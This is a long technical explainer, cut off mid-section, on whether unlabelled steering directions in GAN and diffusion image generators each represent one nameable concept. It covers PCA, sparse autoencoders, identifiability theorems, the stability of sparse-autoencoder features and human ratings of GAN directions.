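# Unlabelled directions in image generators: whether each means one concept, and why editing one word can change another

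## How image generators use codes and words, and what a direction is

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from random numbers, a written prompt, or both. Along the way, it computes many vectors, which are lists of numbers. Adding another vector to one of these can often change the picture, for example by making the same face smile or the same street wet. Researchers call the added vector a direction. They can build one from labelled examples, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, or search the generator's own vectors for patterns without using labels. The second method, called unsupervised discovery, can find attributes that nobody thought to look for, but nobody knows beforehand what each direction does or whether it does only one thing. In generators that take prompts, editing the vector for one word can also change how the picture shows another.

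### Random codes and repeated denoising

The simpler kind of generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator function G turns a code z into an image G(z). The code is a short list of random numbers. BigGAN, which draws everyday objects and animals, uses 120 numbers, and the face generator ProgGAN uses 512. Voynov and Babenko (2020) experiment with both in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*. During training, a discriminator network estimates whether a picture is real or generated, and the training procedure adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The generator improves only through the discriminator's responses and, as *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out, never receives a real photograph. Once training ends, G is fixed, so the same code gives the same picture, and a small change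 in the code usually gives a slightly different one.

A diffusion model makes its picture by repeated denoising. To train one, developers add random noise ε to a picture and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the training loss as

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the picture at noise level t, y is the prompt, τ(y) is the encoded prompt, and ε_θ is the noise the network predicts. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and runs the network again on the result, typically for 25 to 1,000 rounds. In this design, the program denoises a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the final state into pixels.

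Many different bears could fit the prompt. A random seed determines the starting noise, and the noise determines which bear appears. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt as selecting a distribution of images and the noise as selecting one image from it.

### One prompt with two subjects

A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "a bear and a bird", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*), has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Common words get one token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, "pelican" becomes "pe", "lic" and "an" (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025, *Follow the Flow*). The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and end, then pads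 the sequence to a fixed length. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of diffusion models, that length is 77, so this example fills seven places and padding fills the other 70.

Each token is then assigned a vector from a lookup table, so "bear" starts with the same vector in every prompt. The text encoder then passes information between token positions through a series of layers. Its output for each token is a contextual embedding, a vector that may also contain information about the surrounding words. This is useful because a seal on a rock and a seal on a letter should look different.

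In CLIP, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. In T5, another common encoder, each token can draw on every other, as *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains. In the example prompt, CLIP's vector for "bird" can therefore contain information about the bear, but not the reverse. Similarly, "seal" has exactly the same CLIP vector in "a seal on a rock" and "a seal on a letter", so only the vectors for later tokens can distinguish the two meanings.

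Some of those later tokens do not name anything. CLIP's training uses the end marker's vector to represent the whole text. Padding also receives information about the prompt because CLIP does not block it, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out. End markers, padding and fixed template words can therefore all serve as summary tokens, which carry information about the prompt without standing for any object in the scene.

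The token vectors reach the picture through cross-attention. At each denoising step every location in the unfinished image produces a query vector, and every token produces a key vector and a value vector. The better a query matches a key, the more weight that token gets at that location:

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m), output = MV

where m is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each location receives a weighted average of the tokens' values. A spot on the bear's back might take 0.6 of its mixture from "bear", 0.1 from "bird" and 0.3 from everything else (the numbers are invented). Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted such weights for an image with a bear and a bird, and the bear's pixels did go mostly with the word "bear". But softmax weights are never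 exactly zero. In principle every location takes at least a trace from every token.

SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023) works this way. It has two text encoders and a U-Net, an image network that narrows to a bottleneck in the middle and widens again. Skierś and colleagues ran most of their large-scale experiments on SDXL and a faster version of it.

Newer generators often replace cross-attention with joint attention. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced the design for Stable Diffusion 3. It lines up text tokens and image patches in one sequence and lets all of them exchange information, with separate weights for text and for image. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, write it as a single formula, in which the subscripts t and i mark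 text and image and the semicolon joins two lists end to end:

A = softmax([Q_t; Q_i][K_t; K_i]ᵀ/√m)[V_t; V_i]

Under cross-attention, the text encoder's output stays fixed while the image changes, whereas joint attention updates the vector for "bear" in every layer, partly from the unfinished image. Most leading models now use joint attention, according to *TIDE* (2026), which lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image as examples. As text encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, while Qwen-Image uses a model trained on language and images together, as *DiTailed* (2026) describes.

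### Adding a direction

Rewriting the prompt is a blunt way to edit. Hertz and colleagues note that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape as well as its colour. A direction gives finer control. If e is one of the generator's internal vectors and d is a direction of the same length, steering replaces e with

e′ = e + λd

and lets the rest of the computation run as before, from the same code or seed. The number λ is the steering strength. It has no natural unit. Voynov and Babenko showed their assessors strengths from −8 to 8 on GAN codes, whereas Skierś and colleagues used 40 for most concepts and 60 for "person" on the token vectors of SDXL, so strengths from different studies say little side by side.

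The vector e can come from several parts of an image generator. In a GAN it can be the code, and the edited picture is then G(z + λd). It can also be the output of an inner layer. The method GANSpace takes its directions from layers of a GAN's generator, and several groups have looked for meaningful directions in the bottleneck of a diffusion model's U-Net. Or e can be the text encoder's output for a single token. The choice affects how much of the picture an edit should change. A GAN code determines the whole picture, so shifting it may change anything, while a person who edits the token for "bear" hopes to change the bear but not the bird or the background.

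### Finding directions without labels

To find a direction for smiling with labels, a classifier marks which generated faces smile, and a flat boundary is fitted between the codes of smiling faces and the rest. The direction is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Without labels, a common approach is to collect many vectors from the generator and break them into parts. Skierś and colleagues, for instance, generate many images from one prompt. For pairs of these images, they compute which small change to a token's vector would move the first image towards the second, then break thousands of these changes into parts.

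Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the lines along which a cloud of vectors spreads most. For vectors x₁, …, x_N with mean μ, it forms the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and returns the unit vectors v for which Cv = sv. The number s is the variance along v, and the component with the largest s comes first. All components stand at right angles to one another.

PCA can mix two concepts in one direction, as in this example with four vectors in a plane: (5, 0), (−5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, −4). The horizontal pair comes from changes in a bear's age, and the slanted pair from changes in the colour of its fur. The mean is zero, the covariance matrix has rows (17, 6) and (6, 8), and the variances along the two components are 20 and 5. The leading component, (0.89, 0.45), accounts for 80% of the variance and lies exactly halfway between the age line and the fur line, so steering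 along it makes the bear older and recolours it. The other component, (0.45, −0.89), makes the bear older and shifts the colour the opposite way. PCA cannot recover both the age line and the fur line, because they are not at right angles and its components always are. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) gives the same reason for choosing a method without that restriction, which is that meaningful directions need not be orthogonal.

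A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the right angles and asks for economy instead. It is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the top-k version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, the formulas are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc scores every dictionary entry against the input x, after subtracting a learned offset b from x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per entry, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the chosen columns, each multiplied by its score. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². Each entry is a feature, with an activation (its score on a given input) and a direction (its column). Skierś and colleagues use 2,048 entries with k = 32 and steer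 with the columns. Entries that never activate are called dead, and researchers discard them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's entries could be dead without countermeasures.

An SAE with four entries and k = 1 can succeed on the four vectors above, where PCA failed. Its entries can be (1, 0) for age, (0.6, 0.8) for fur, and their opposites, with no offset and the same vectors in the encoder. The input (3, 4) then scores 3 on the age entry, 5 on the fur entry, and −3 and −5 on their opposites. TopK keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. The SAE also reconstructs the other three inputs exactly, so age and fur each get their own entries.

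The success depends on k, though. With k = 2, a dictionary that holds the two PCA components and their opposites also rebuilds all four vectors without error, so the training loss is no lower for a dictionary of age and fur. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an autoencoder with k = 1 and unlimited entries can reconstruct everything by placing an entry next to every possible input. The dictionary then reveals no structure. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an entry means something, and someone has to check by steering with the entry and looking at the pictures.

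### What a single-concept direction should do

Voynov and Babenko asked their assessors whether a direction worked consistently for different codes, and whether it affected a single factor that was easy to interpret. The second question combines two tests, and adding steering strength makes four in total.

People should be able to name the effect, and different people who see the same before-and-after pairs should choose similar names. The effect should be consistent, because a direction that ages one face and darkens the next has no stable meaning, however clear each change looks. It should also be selective, changing little else in the picture, and graded, growing gradually as the steering strength rises. Voynov and Babenko show why grading matters by describing a direction that turns every image into the same picture. Its effect is perfectly consistent but useless for editing, and they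 added a term to their training loss to keep such directions out.

Selectivity is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on which changes the observer counts as separate. Suppose a direction makes people look older and also gives them glasses. One observer might call this a single change, "age", because older people wear glasses more often, while another might report two changes, and neither would be misreading the pictures. A finding that a direction changes one thing always depends on a list of things that could have changed, even if the study doesn't write that list down.

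A direction can fall short in three main ways. An entangled direction changes two or more nameable things at once, like the leading PCA component in the bear example. Voynov and Babenko found that random directions in a GAN trained on handwritten digits typically altered several properties of the digit together. An inert direction produces no significant change of meaning, even though the added vector is not zero. An artefact direction produces stray textures or chaotic pixel changes instead of a coherent attribute. Skierś and colleagues report inert and artefact directions among the failures of their method.

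These labels hold only at a stated strength. A direction that does nothing at λ = 5 may work well at 40 and ruin the picture at 200, so "inert" can mean that the strength tested was too low. The three types also don't cover every direction, since a direction may have a coherent and repeatable effect that people have no word for.

### When the edited vector belongs to a word

Skierś and colleagues look for directions using single-subject prompts of the form "A picture of" followed by the concept. Suppose one such direction passes every test on "a picture of a bear": the bear ages gradually and nothing else changes. But when someone adds it to the token "bear" in "a bear and a bird", the bird turns grey and ragged too. This is cross-token interference, where changing one token changes how another word is depicted. Semantic leakage is a related fault that occurs without any edit, when a word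 is depicted with a meaning or property that belongs to another word and that the prompt's writer did not ask for.

Interference is unsurprising because contextual embeddings mix words and attention lets every image location draw on every token. Skierś and colleagues assume that a token mostly controls its own concept, and they list the exceptions among their method's limitations.

Does a direction found without labels stand for one concept that people can name, and does editing one word's vector leave the other words' pictures unchanged? Only the first question applies to a GAN code, which has no words to interfere with. Both matter when testing whether an edit to a token's vector is selective, and one spoiled picture cannot separate them. The bird may look ragged because the direction really means "everything here is old", which the prompt with one subject could not reveal. Or the direction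 may be sound, and the generator may pass any change in "bear" on to the bird. Adding other directions to the same token would help to decide between these explanations. If all of them change the bird, the problem is how the generator uses the token. If only the ageing direction does, the direction is the more likely cause.

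## Theory: when unlabelled data can single out one concept

Whether a direction stands for one concept is partly a mathematical question. Suppose faces vary along two independent scales, age and smile, and a method receives only the faces. In general, the method cannot work out which changes belong to age and which to smile. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). A disentangled representation is a code in which each number controls one such scale, or factor.

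### Two sets of axes for the same faces

Let age a and smile s be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let a generator G(a, s) draw the face. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (a + s)/√2, w = (s − a)/√2

Both new numbers have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(E[s²] − E[a²]) = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. So u and w are independent standard normals too, just like a and s. A second generator can take them as its inputs:

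G′(u, w) = G((u − w)/√2, (u + w)/√2)

G′ draws every face exactly as often as G does, so no number of faces could provide evidence for G over G′. But each axis of G′ mixes age and smile. Raising u by 1 raises both by 0.71, while raising w by 1 raises smile by 0.71 and lowers age by the same amount. Rotating the axes by 10 or 30 degrees would also mix the two factors without changing how often each face is drawn.

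The normal distribution makes this easy because rotating it leaves it unchanged, but the theorem needs only independence. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) have at least two entries and a density that factorises as p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, meaning that ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j at almost every point.

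The proof builds f in steps. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1, and then replaces each percentile by the value that a standard normal variable has there. The factors are now independent normals, so the proof can rotate them as in the example, using a rotation matrix A with no zero entries. Finally it undoes the first two conversions. With g for the percentile step and h for the normal step,

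f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z))))

Only A mixes the coordinates, because g and h act on each one separately. A method that correctly recovered the factors behind one generator would therefore be wrong about the other, and we cannot tell from the images which generator produced them.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but its conclusion can fail for linear ones. If two factors are uniform instead of normal, their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, and at the diamond's top corner only one value of the other coordinate is possible, so the new coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis, an older method for linear mixtures, uses this dependence to find the original axes, provided at most one factor is normal. To keep the new coordinates independent in the uniform case, the theorem's f has to bend the axes as well as rotate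 them. Someone with a trained generator also has more information than its images provide, because they can change the code slightly and measure how the picture changes. The theorem therefore doesn't make the search for directions hopeless, but success has to come from some assumption that the images alone do not supply.

### Twelve thousand small models

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time in practice. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Each version added a different penalty or constraint meant to separate the factors. The team ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same network design and a code of ten numbers. The pictures showed simple shapes,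 cars and other objects with known factors, so the team could compute six scores for how well the codes separated those factors.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Often a lucky run at a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run at a good one.

The team found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free measures had no clear relation to the scores. Settings that did well with one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the data set and the score stayed the same. That figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled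 Representations* by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), covers over 14,000 models and eight data sets. It also reports that different scores do not always identify the same codes as disentangled.

These models are much smaller than SDXL, and the percentages are not direct evidence about directions in a modern generator. They are still a reason for caution when a paper displays one well-separated model, because that shows only that such a model exists, not that the method finds one reliably.

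### What PCA assumes

PCA can single out the axes only if they are at right angles, which they were not in the bear example, and their variances differ. In the example with age and smile, the variances are equal and the covariance matrix C is the identity matrix, so Cv = v for every vector v. Every direction can then be a principal component, and the pair the software returns depends on the details of its arithmetic.

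Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties do almost as much damage. Suppose age and smile are at right angles, with variances of 1.00 and 0.98. An estimate of their covariance from 10,000 vectors typically has an error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. An error of size c tilts the leading component by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c/(s₁ − s₂) = 0.02/0.02 = 1

so θ is 22.5 degrees. The component that should be pure age becomes 0.92 parts age and 0.38 parts smile, even with 10,000 examples.

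A large variance also doesn't imply an important meaning, because variance depends on how the network happens to scale its coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate of an inner layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for that coordinate by ten leaves every picture unchanged. But it increases the variance along that coordinate a hundredfold, which may make PCA rank it first.

Dropping the requirement that axes be at right angles, without replacing it, leaves the axes even less determined. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out that a linear autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its inputs finds the subspace spanned by the top principal components, but not the components themselves. Any set of axes that spans that subspace reconstructs the inputs equally well. A method can therefore find the right subspace and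 still return axes that mix its concepts.

### Right angles in the picture

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also rely on right angles, but between the effects of the factors on the picture. Let f turn the factors into an image, so that ∂f/∂zᵢ lists how every pixel changes per small step in factor i. Their main assumption, functional orthogonality, is that at every point

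(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

This can rule out the rotated generator G′. If age and smile cause perpendicular pixel changes g_a and g_s under G, then under G′ a step in u changes the pixels by (g_a + g_s)/√2 and a step in w changes them by (g_s − g_a)/√2. Their dot product is (‖g_s‖² − ‖g_a‖²)/2. For example, if g_a has length 3 and g_s has length 1, the dot product is −4, so G′ violates the rule, which G satisfies. G′ satisfies the rule only where both factors change the picture equally strongly.

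Orthogonality alone isn't enough to single out one set of factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. Its position can be described by two distances, x and y, or by its distance from the centre and an angle. Moving outward and moving around the centre are perpendicular, so both descriptions are orthogonal. The paper gives two ways to choose between such descriptions. The first requires the factors to be statistically independent, with at most one normally distributed, as in independent component analysis. The second allows dependent factors, but they must have bounded ranges and every combination of their values must be possible. On a rectangular field, x and y meet this condition, but distance and angle don't, because the ball's maximum distance from the centre depends on the angle.

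Both results also require f to be invertible and extremely smooth, and they restrict how the factors' effects may change when several factors vary together. The factors are then unique except for their order and the scale along each axis. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem covers all generators, while Simon and colleagues consider only those that meet their conditions.

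Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept, not as something to verify in a given data set. Their main test used artificial data with three, six or nine known factors and 720 normalizing flows, which are networks that can be run backwards exactly. Flows without an orthogonality penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while flows with it often recovered them almost perfectly. The second test used a variational autoencoder, whose usual design encourages orthogonality as a side effect. Removing that effect lowered one separation score from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of 3D shapes. Orthogonality therefore helped small models separate the factors, but the paper leaves open how to enforce it efficiently in large ones.

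The usual training losses for GANs and diffusion models contain no term that favours perpendicular effects, so there is little reason to expect the effects to be more than roughly perpendicular. In a common kind of GAN, the code consists of independent, normally distributed numbers. If those numbers are the factors, neither result applies, because more than one factor is normally distributed and none has a bounded range.

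The definition itself is open to doubt. Smiling and ageing both crease the skin around the eyes, so their effects overlap in the same pixels and need not be perpendicular, yet people can easily tell a smile from old age. The requirement that every combination be possible is also demanding, since a generator that never draws a bearded baby fails it for age and beards.

### When sparsity makes the answer unique

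Sparsity can also solve the rotation problem. Suppose each face differed from the average in age or in smile, but never in both. The codes would then lie on two crossing lines. Only axes along those lines would describe every face with a single number, whereas axes turned by 45 degrees would require two.

Dictionary learning, the older field behind sparse autoencoders, makes this precise. It writes each vector as x = Dz, where D corresponds to the decoder matrix and z has at most k non-zero numbers. The spark of D is the size of the smallest set of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some non-trivial combination of them adds up to zero. If

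spark(D) > 2k

then no vector has two different descriptions with k entries or fewer. To see why, suppose Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero numbers. A non-zero difference would give a dependent set of at most 2k columns, which the condition forbids, so z and z′ must be equal.

Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and only k = 1 can satisfy the condition. This fits the bear example, whose vectors lay in a plane and where only k = 1 favoured the age and fur entries over PCA's mixed axes. More generally, the spark of d-dimensional vectors is at most d + 1, so k can be no larger than d/2.

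The spark condition makes the description unique once the dictionary is known. Finding the dictionary itself takes more, because the data must also use its entries in enough different combinations. If every old bear in the data were grey and every young one brown, no amount of sparsity could separate age from colour. Computing the spark is also NP-hard, which in practice puts it out of reach for large dictionaries. Researchers often use the restricted isometry property instead, which requires that

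(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some small δ. Roughly, any small group of entries has to be close to perpendicular, although the dictionary as a whole may hold far more entries than the space has dimensions.

These guarantees describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Wang and colleagues proved that an autoencoder that puts its features in order recovers the true dictionary exactly if the spark condition holds and training finds the global minimum. On artificial data, the entries this ordered autoencoder learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), against 0.48 for an ordinary top-k autoencoder. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, it kept features in a more consistent order across seeds than two competing designs, but its features were less similar between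 runs on average.

### Sparse autoencoders in practice

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests how unstable ordinary sparse autoencoders are. Paulo and Belrose trained them on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

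For the small language model Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Adding more runs only slowly increased the share of features with a counterpart in another dictionary. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. An older design, which penalises the total activation instead of keeping the top k, was more stable.

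The features a dictionary contains depend on its size as well as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, mainly for the language model GPT-2 Small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 entries. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions because they captured information it had missed. Others made the reconstructions worse because they repeated information it already had, often as finer versions of its existing features. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text when the dictionary grew.

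Larger dictionaries can also fuse concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time. A dictionary of nine entries, one for each combination, needs to activate only one. Sparsity therefore favours an entry for "blue square", even though its direction would entangle colour with shape.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Parts like these accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. The decomposition is therefore far from complete, but it shows that many features in a large dictionary are not basic units.

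Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of basic units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every vector is a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed directions, called atoms. If the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries. Their second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every atom. With a suitable k, training such a dictionary to near the best possible loss should recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones.

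Three predictions follow, and the team tested them on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. First, features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. Second, dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. They shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas PCA shared at most 15%. Third, a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. A feature for texts beginning with "a" faded at middle sizes and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the team raised k for the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that too small a k had caused the split.

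The 70% measures something different from the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose report. Peng and colleagues ask whether the features of a small dictionary reappear in bigger ones. Paulo and Belrose compare two large dictionaries of equal size, which contain many rare features, and they also require the encoder vectors to match. They also found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, although many unshared features were often active too. A stable core of common features with an unstable tail of rare ones would fit both studies. It would not prove that atoms exist, because a mixture that training reliably favours would also persist.

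In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to remove the instability. They first show that two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still report different active features for the same input. For example, if four entries lie in one plane, the first two can build any vector in that plane, and so can the last two. In their main theorem, they prove that both the dictionary and the activations are nearly unique if reconstruction error is low, the entries occur in varied combinations, and a relaxed version of restricted isometry holds for the combinations that actually occur. When they checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

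The proposed changes are to allow negative activations, to penalise entries that are far from perpendicular, and to use an encoder that works in several steps. On artificial data, the overlap between the sets of features active in two runs rose from 0.11 to 0.997. Results on real networks were mixed. For Pythia 160M, the ordinary top-k design had an overlap of 0.40. Negative activations alone raised it to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53 and adding the new encoder lowered it to 0.38. On DINOv2, which turns images into vectors but does not generate images, the version with the penalty did best at 0.59, against 0.52 for the ordinary design.

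DINOv2 is the only vision network in these tests, and it does not generate images, so none of the figures come from an image generator. The dictionary that Skierś and colleagues use for token vectors is small compared with those tested here. This may make it more stable, but the only way to find out is to retrain it with other seeds.

### Unique directions and nameable ones

A direction can be unique without having a name. In the bear example, the two variances are clearly different, so PCA returns the same leading component on every run, but that component mixes age with fur. The theorems about independence, orthogonality and sparsity have the same limit, because they single out factors that satisfy a mathematical condition, whether or not people have a word for them.

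A feature can also be easy to name even if another run would not find it. On the football field, people can name x and y as easily as distance and angle. Paulo and Belrose found similar cases among features that appeared in only one of two runs. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Features that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but a clear name is still weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

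Researchers therefore need to train again with new seeds to check whether a direction is unique, and show people the edited pictures to check whether they can name it. Nelson and colleagues measured something close to both for their four designs on Pythia 160M. The overlap between runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, while accuracy at detecting concepts chosen in advance ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909. The design with the most stable activations had the lowest accuracy, but the difference was too small to matter.

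## Human judgement: people naming and rating directions in GANs

Most methods for asking people about unlabelled directions come from work on GANs between 2020 and 2022. GANs suited this work because the same code always gives the same picture, so raters can easily compare the picture before and after an edit. The generators are now old, but later studies of diffusion models reuse the questions and so have the same weaknesses.

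### Training directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko start with a trained generator G and leave it unchanged. They train a matrix A, whose K columns a₁, …, a_K are the directions, and a reconstructor R, an image network that receives two pictures and predicts which direction separates them.

At each training step, the program draws a random code z, a random column number k and a random steering strength λ between −6 and 6. It moves strengths closer to zero than 0.5 out to 0.5, because tiny shifts barely change the picture. The generator then draws the pair

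G(z) and G(z + λa_k)

R receives both pictures, without k or λ, and outputs the estimates k̂ and λ̂. Training adjusts R and A together to reduce

L = CE(k, k̂) + 0.25 |λ − λ̂|

where CE, the cross-entropy, is small when R gives the correct column a high probability.

Training can lower this loss by improving R or by making the directions easier to tell apart. If two columns both zoom in, R has trouble telling them apart, so training pushes them towards different effects. A column that zooms in on one picture and darkens the next is also hard to recognise, so training pushes each column towards a consistent effect. The second term favours effects that grow with the steering strength. The columns also need a fixed length, because without one, training often stretched them until almost every code gave the same picture, which made the column trivial to identify.

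Voynov and Babenko hoped that directions whose effects did not interfere would each control a single factor. They show one case of this in a GAN trained on handwritten digits, where a direction that at first changed which digit appeared ended up changing only stroke thickness.

### Easy to tell apart but still mixed

However, the loss does not require each column to represent only one factor. The two PCA components in the bear example both mix age with fur colour, but in opposite ways. Steering forwards and backwards along them gives four different results, so R could identify the direction and its sign every time, and separate directions for age and colour would not improve the loss.

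Voynov and Babenko therefore asked eleven people with backgrounds in machine learning or computer vision to judge the directions. For each assessor, they drew ten random codes and charted the effect of every direction on them. A direction scored 1 if the assessor found it consistent and limited to one easily interpreted factor, and 0 otherwise. The share in the table is the average over assessors and directions.

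| Generator | Learned directions | R's accuracy, random directions | R's accuracy, learned directions | Share interpretable, random | Share interpretable, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 46% | 88% | 6% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 99% | 0% | 26% |
| ProgGAN faces | 200 | 60% | 90% | 29% | 30% |
| BigGAN objects | 120 | 76% | 85% | 19% | 69% |

On anime faces, R identified the learned directions almost perfectly, yet people accepted only about a quarter of them. On ProgGAN faces, training raised R's accuracy by 30 percentage points but raised the share of directions people accepted by only one point. The ranking of the four generators by R's accuracy is the reverse of their ranking by people's judgements. The generators differ in too many ways for this to establish a general rule, but it shows that R's accuracy is a poor substitute for asking people.

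Two experiments that hold the generator fixed are more informative. On the digits, removing the strength term from the loss left R's accuracy at 88% but cut the share of interpretable directions from 47% to 27%. On BigGAN, training only 15 directions gave 99% accuracy and a 30% interpretable share, while training 120 gave 85% and 69%. Voynov and Babenko's explanation is that a small set of directions is easy to tell apart even if each one mixes several factors, so training does little to separate the factors.

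In BigGAN, 69% of the learned directions were interpretable, compared with 66% of the directions obtained without a search, by changing one number of the code at a time. The search made more difference to the kind of effect. Of the interpretable directions, 45% of the learned ones changed geometry, for example by zooming or rotating, against 17% of the single-number ones. The search also found a direction that turns the background white. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce training data for a network that separates objects from backgrounds in real photographs. The network was competitive with other methods that used equally little labelling, which is good evidence that the direction works on many images. The 69% also counts repeats, and Voynov and Babenko report that larger sets of directions often contain duplicates, so 83 interpretable directions do not necessarily represent 83 different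 concepts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, applied the method to the bottleneck of a diffusion model's U-Net. In their first attempt, one direction turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, because that made R's task easy. They then added a discriminator to keep the edited pictures realistic. Sixteen people with a background in computer vision judged the new directions, with two people judging each one. They accepted 52% of 32 directions for digits, 36% of 128 for anime faces, 31% of 256 for dogs and 28% of 256 for photographed faces. Ranking the four datasets by R's accuracy again gave exactly the reverse order. One entangled direction changed both the thickness and the width of a digit, and R could still identify such directions easily.

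### Three other objectives

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) look for the largest variations inside the generator. The StyleGAN family of GANs converts the random code into an intermediate vector w and feeds w to every layer. For these models, the researchers sample a million values of w and apply PCA. BigGAN has no such vector, so they apply PCA to the activations of its first linear layer. They then use linear regression to find the change in the random code that corresponds to each component.

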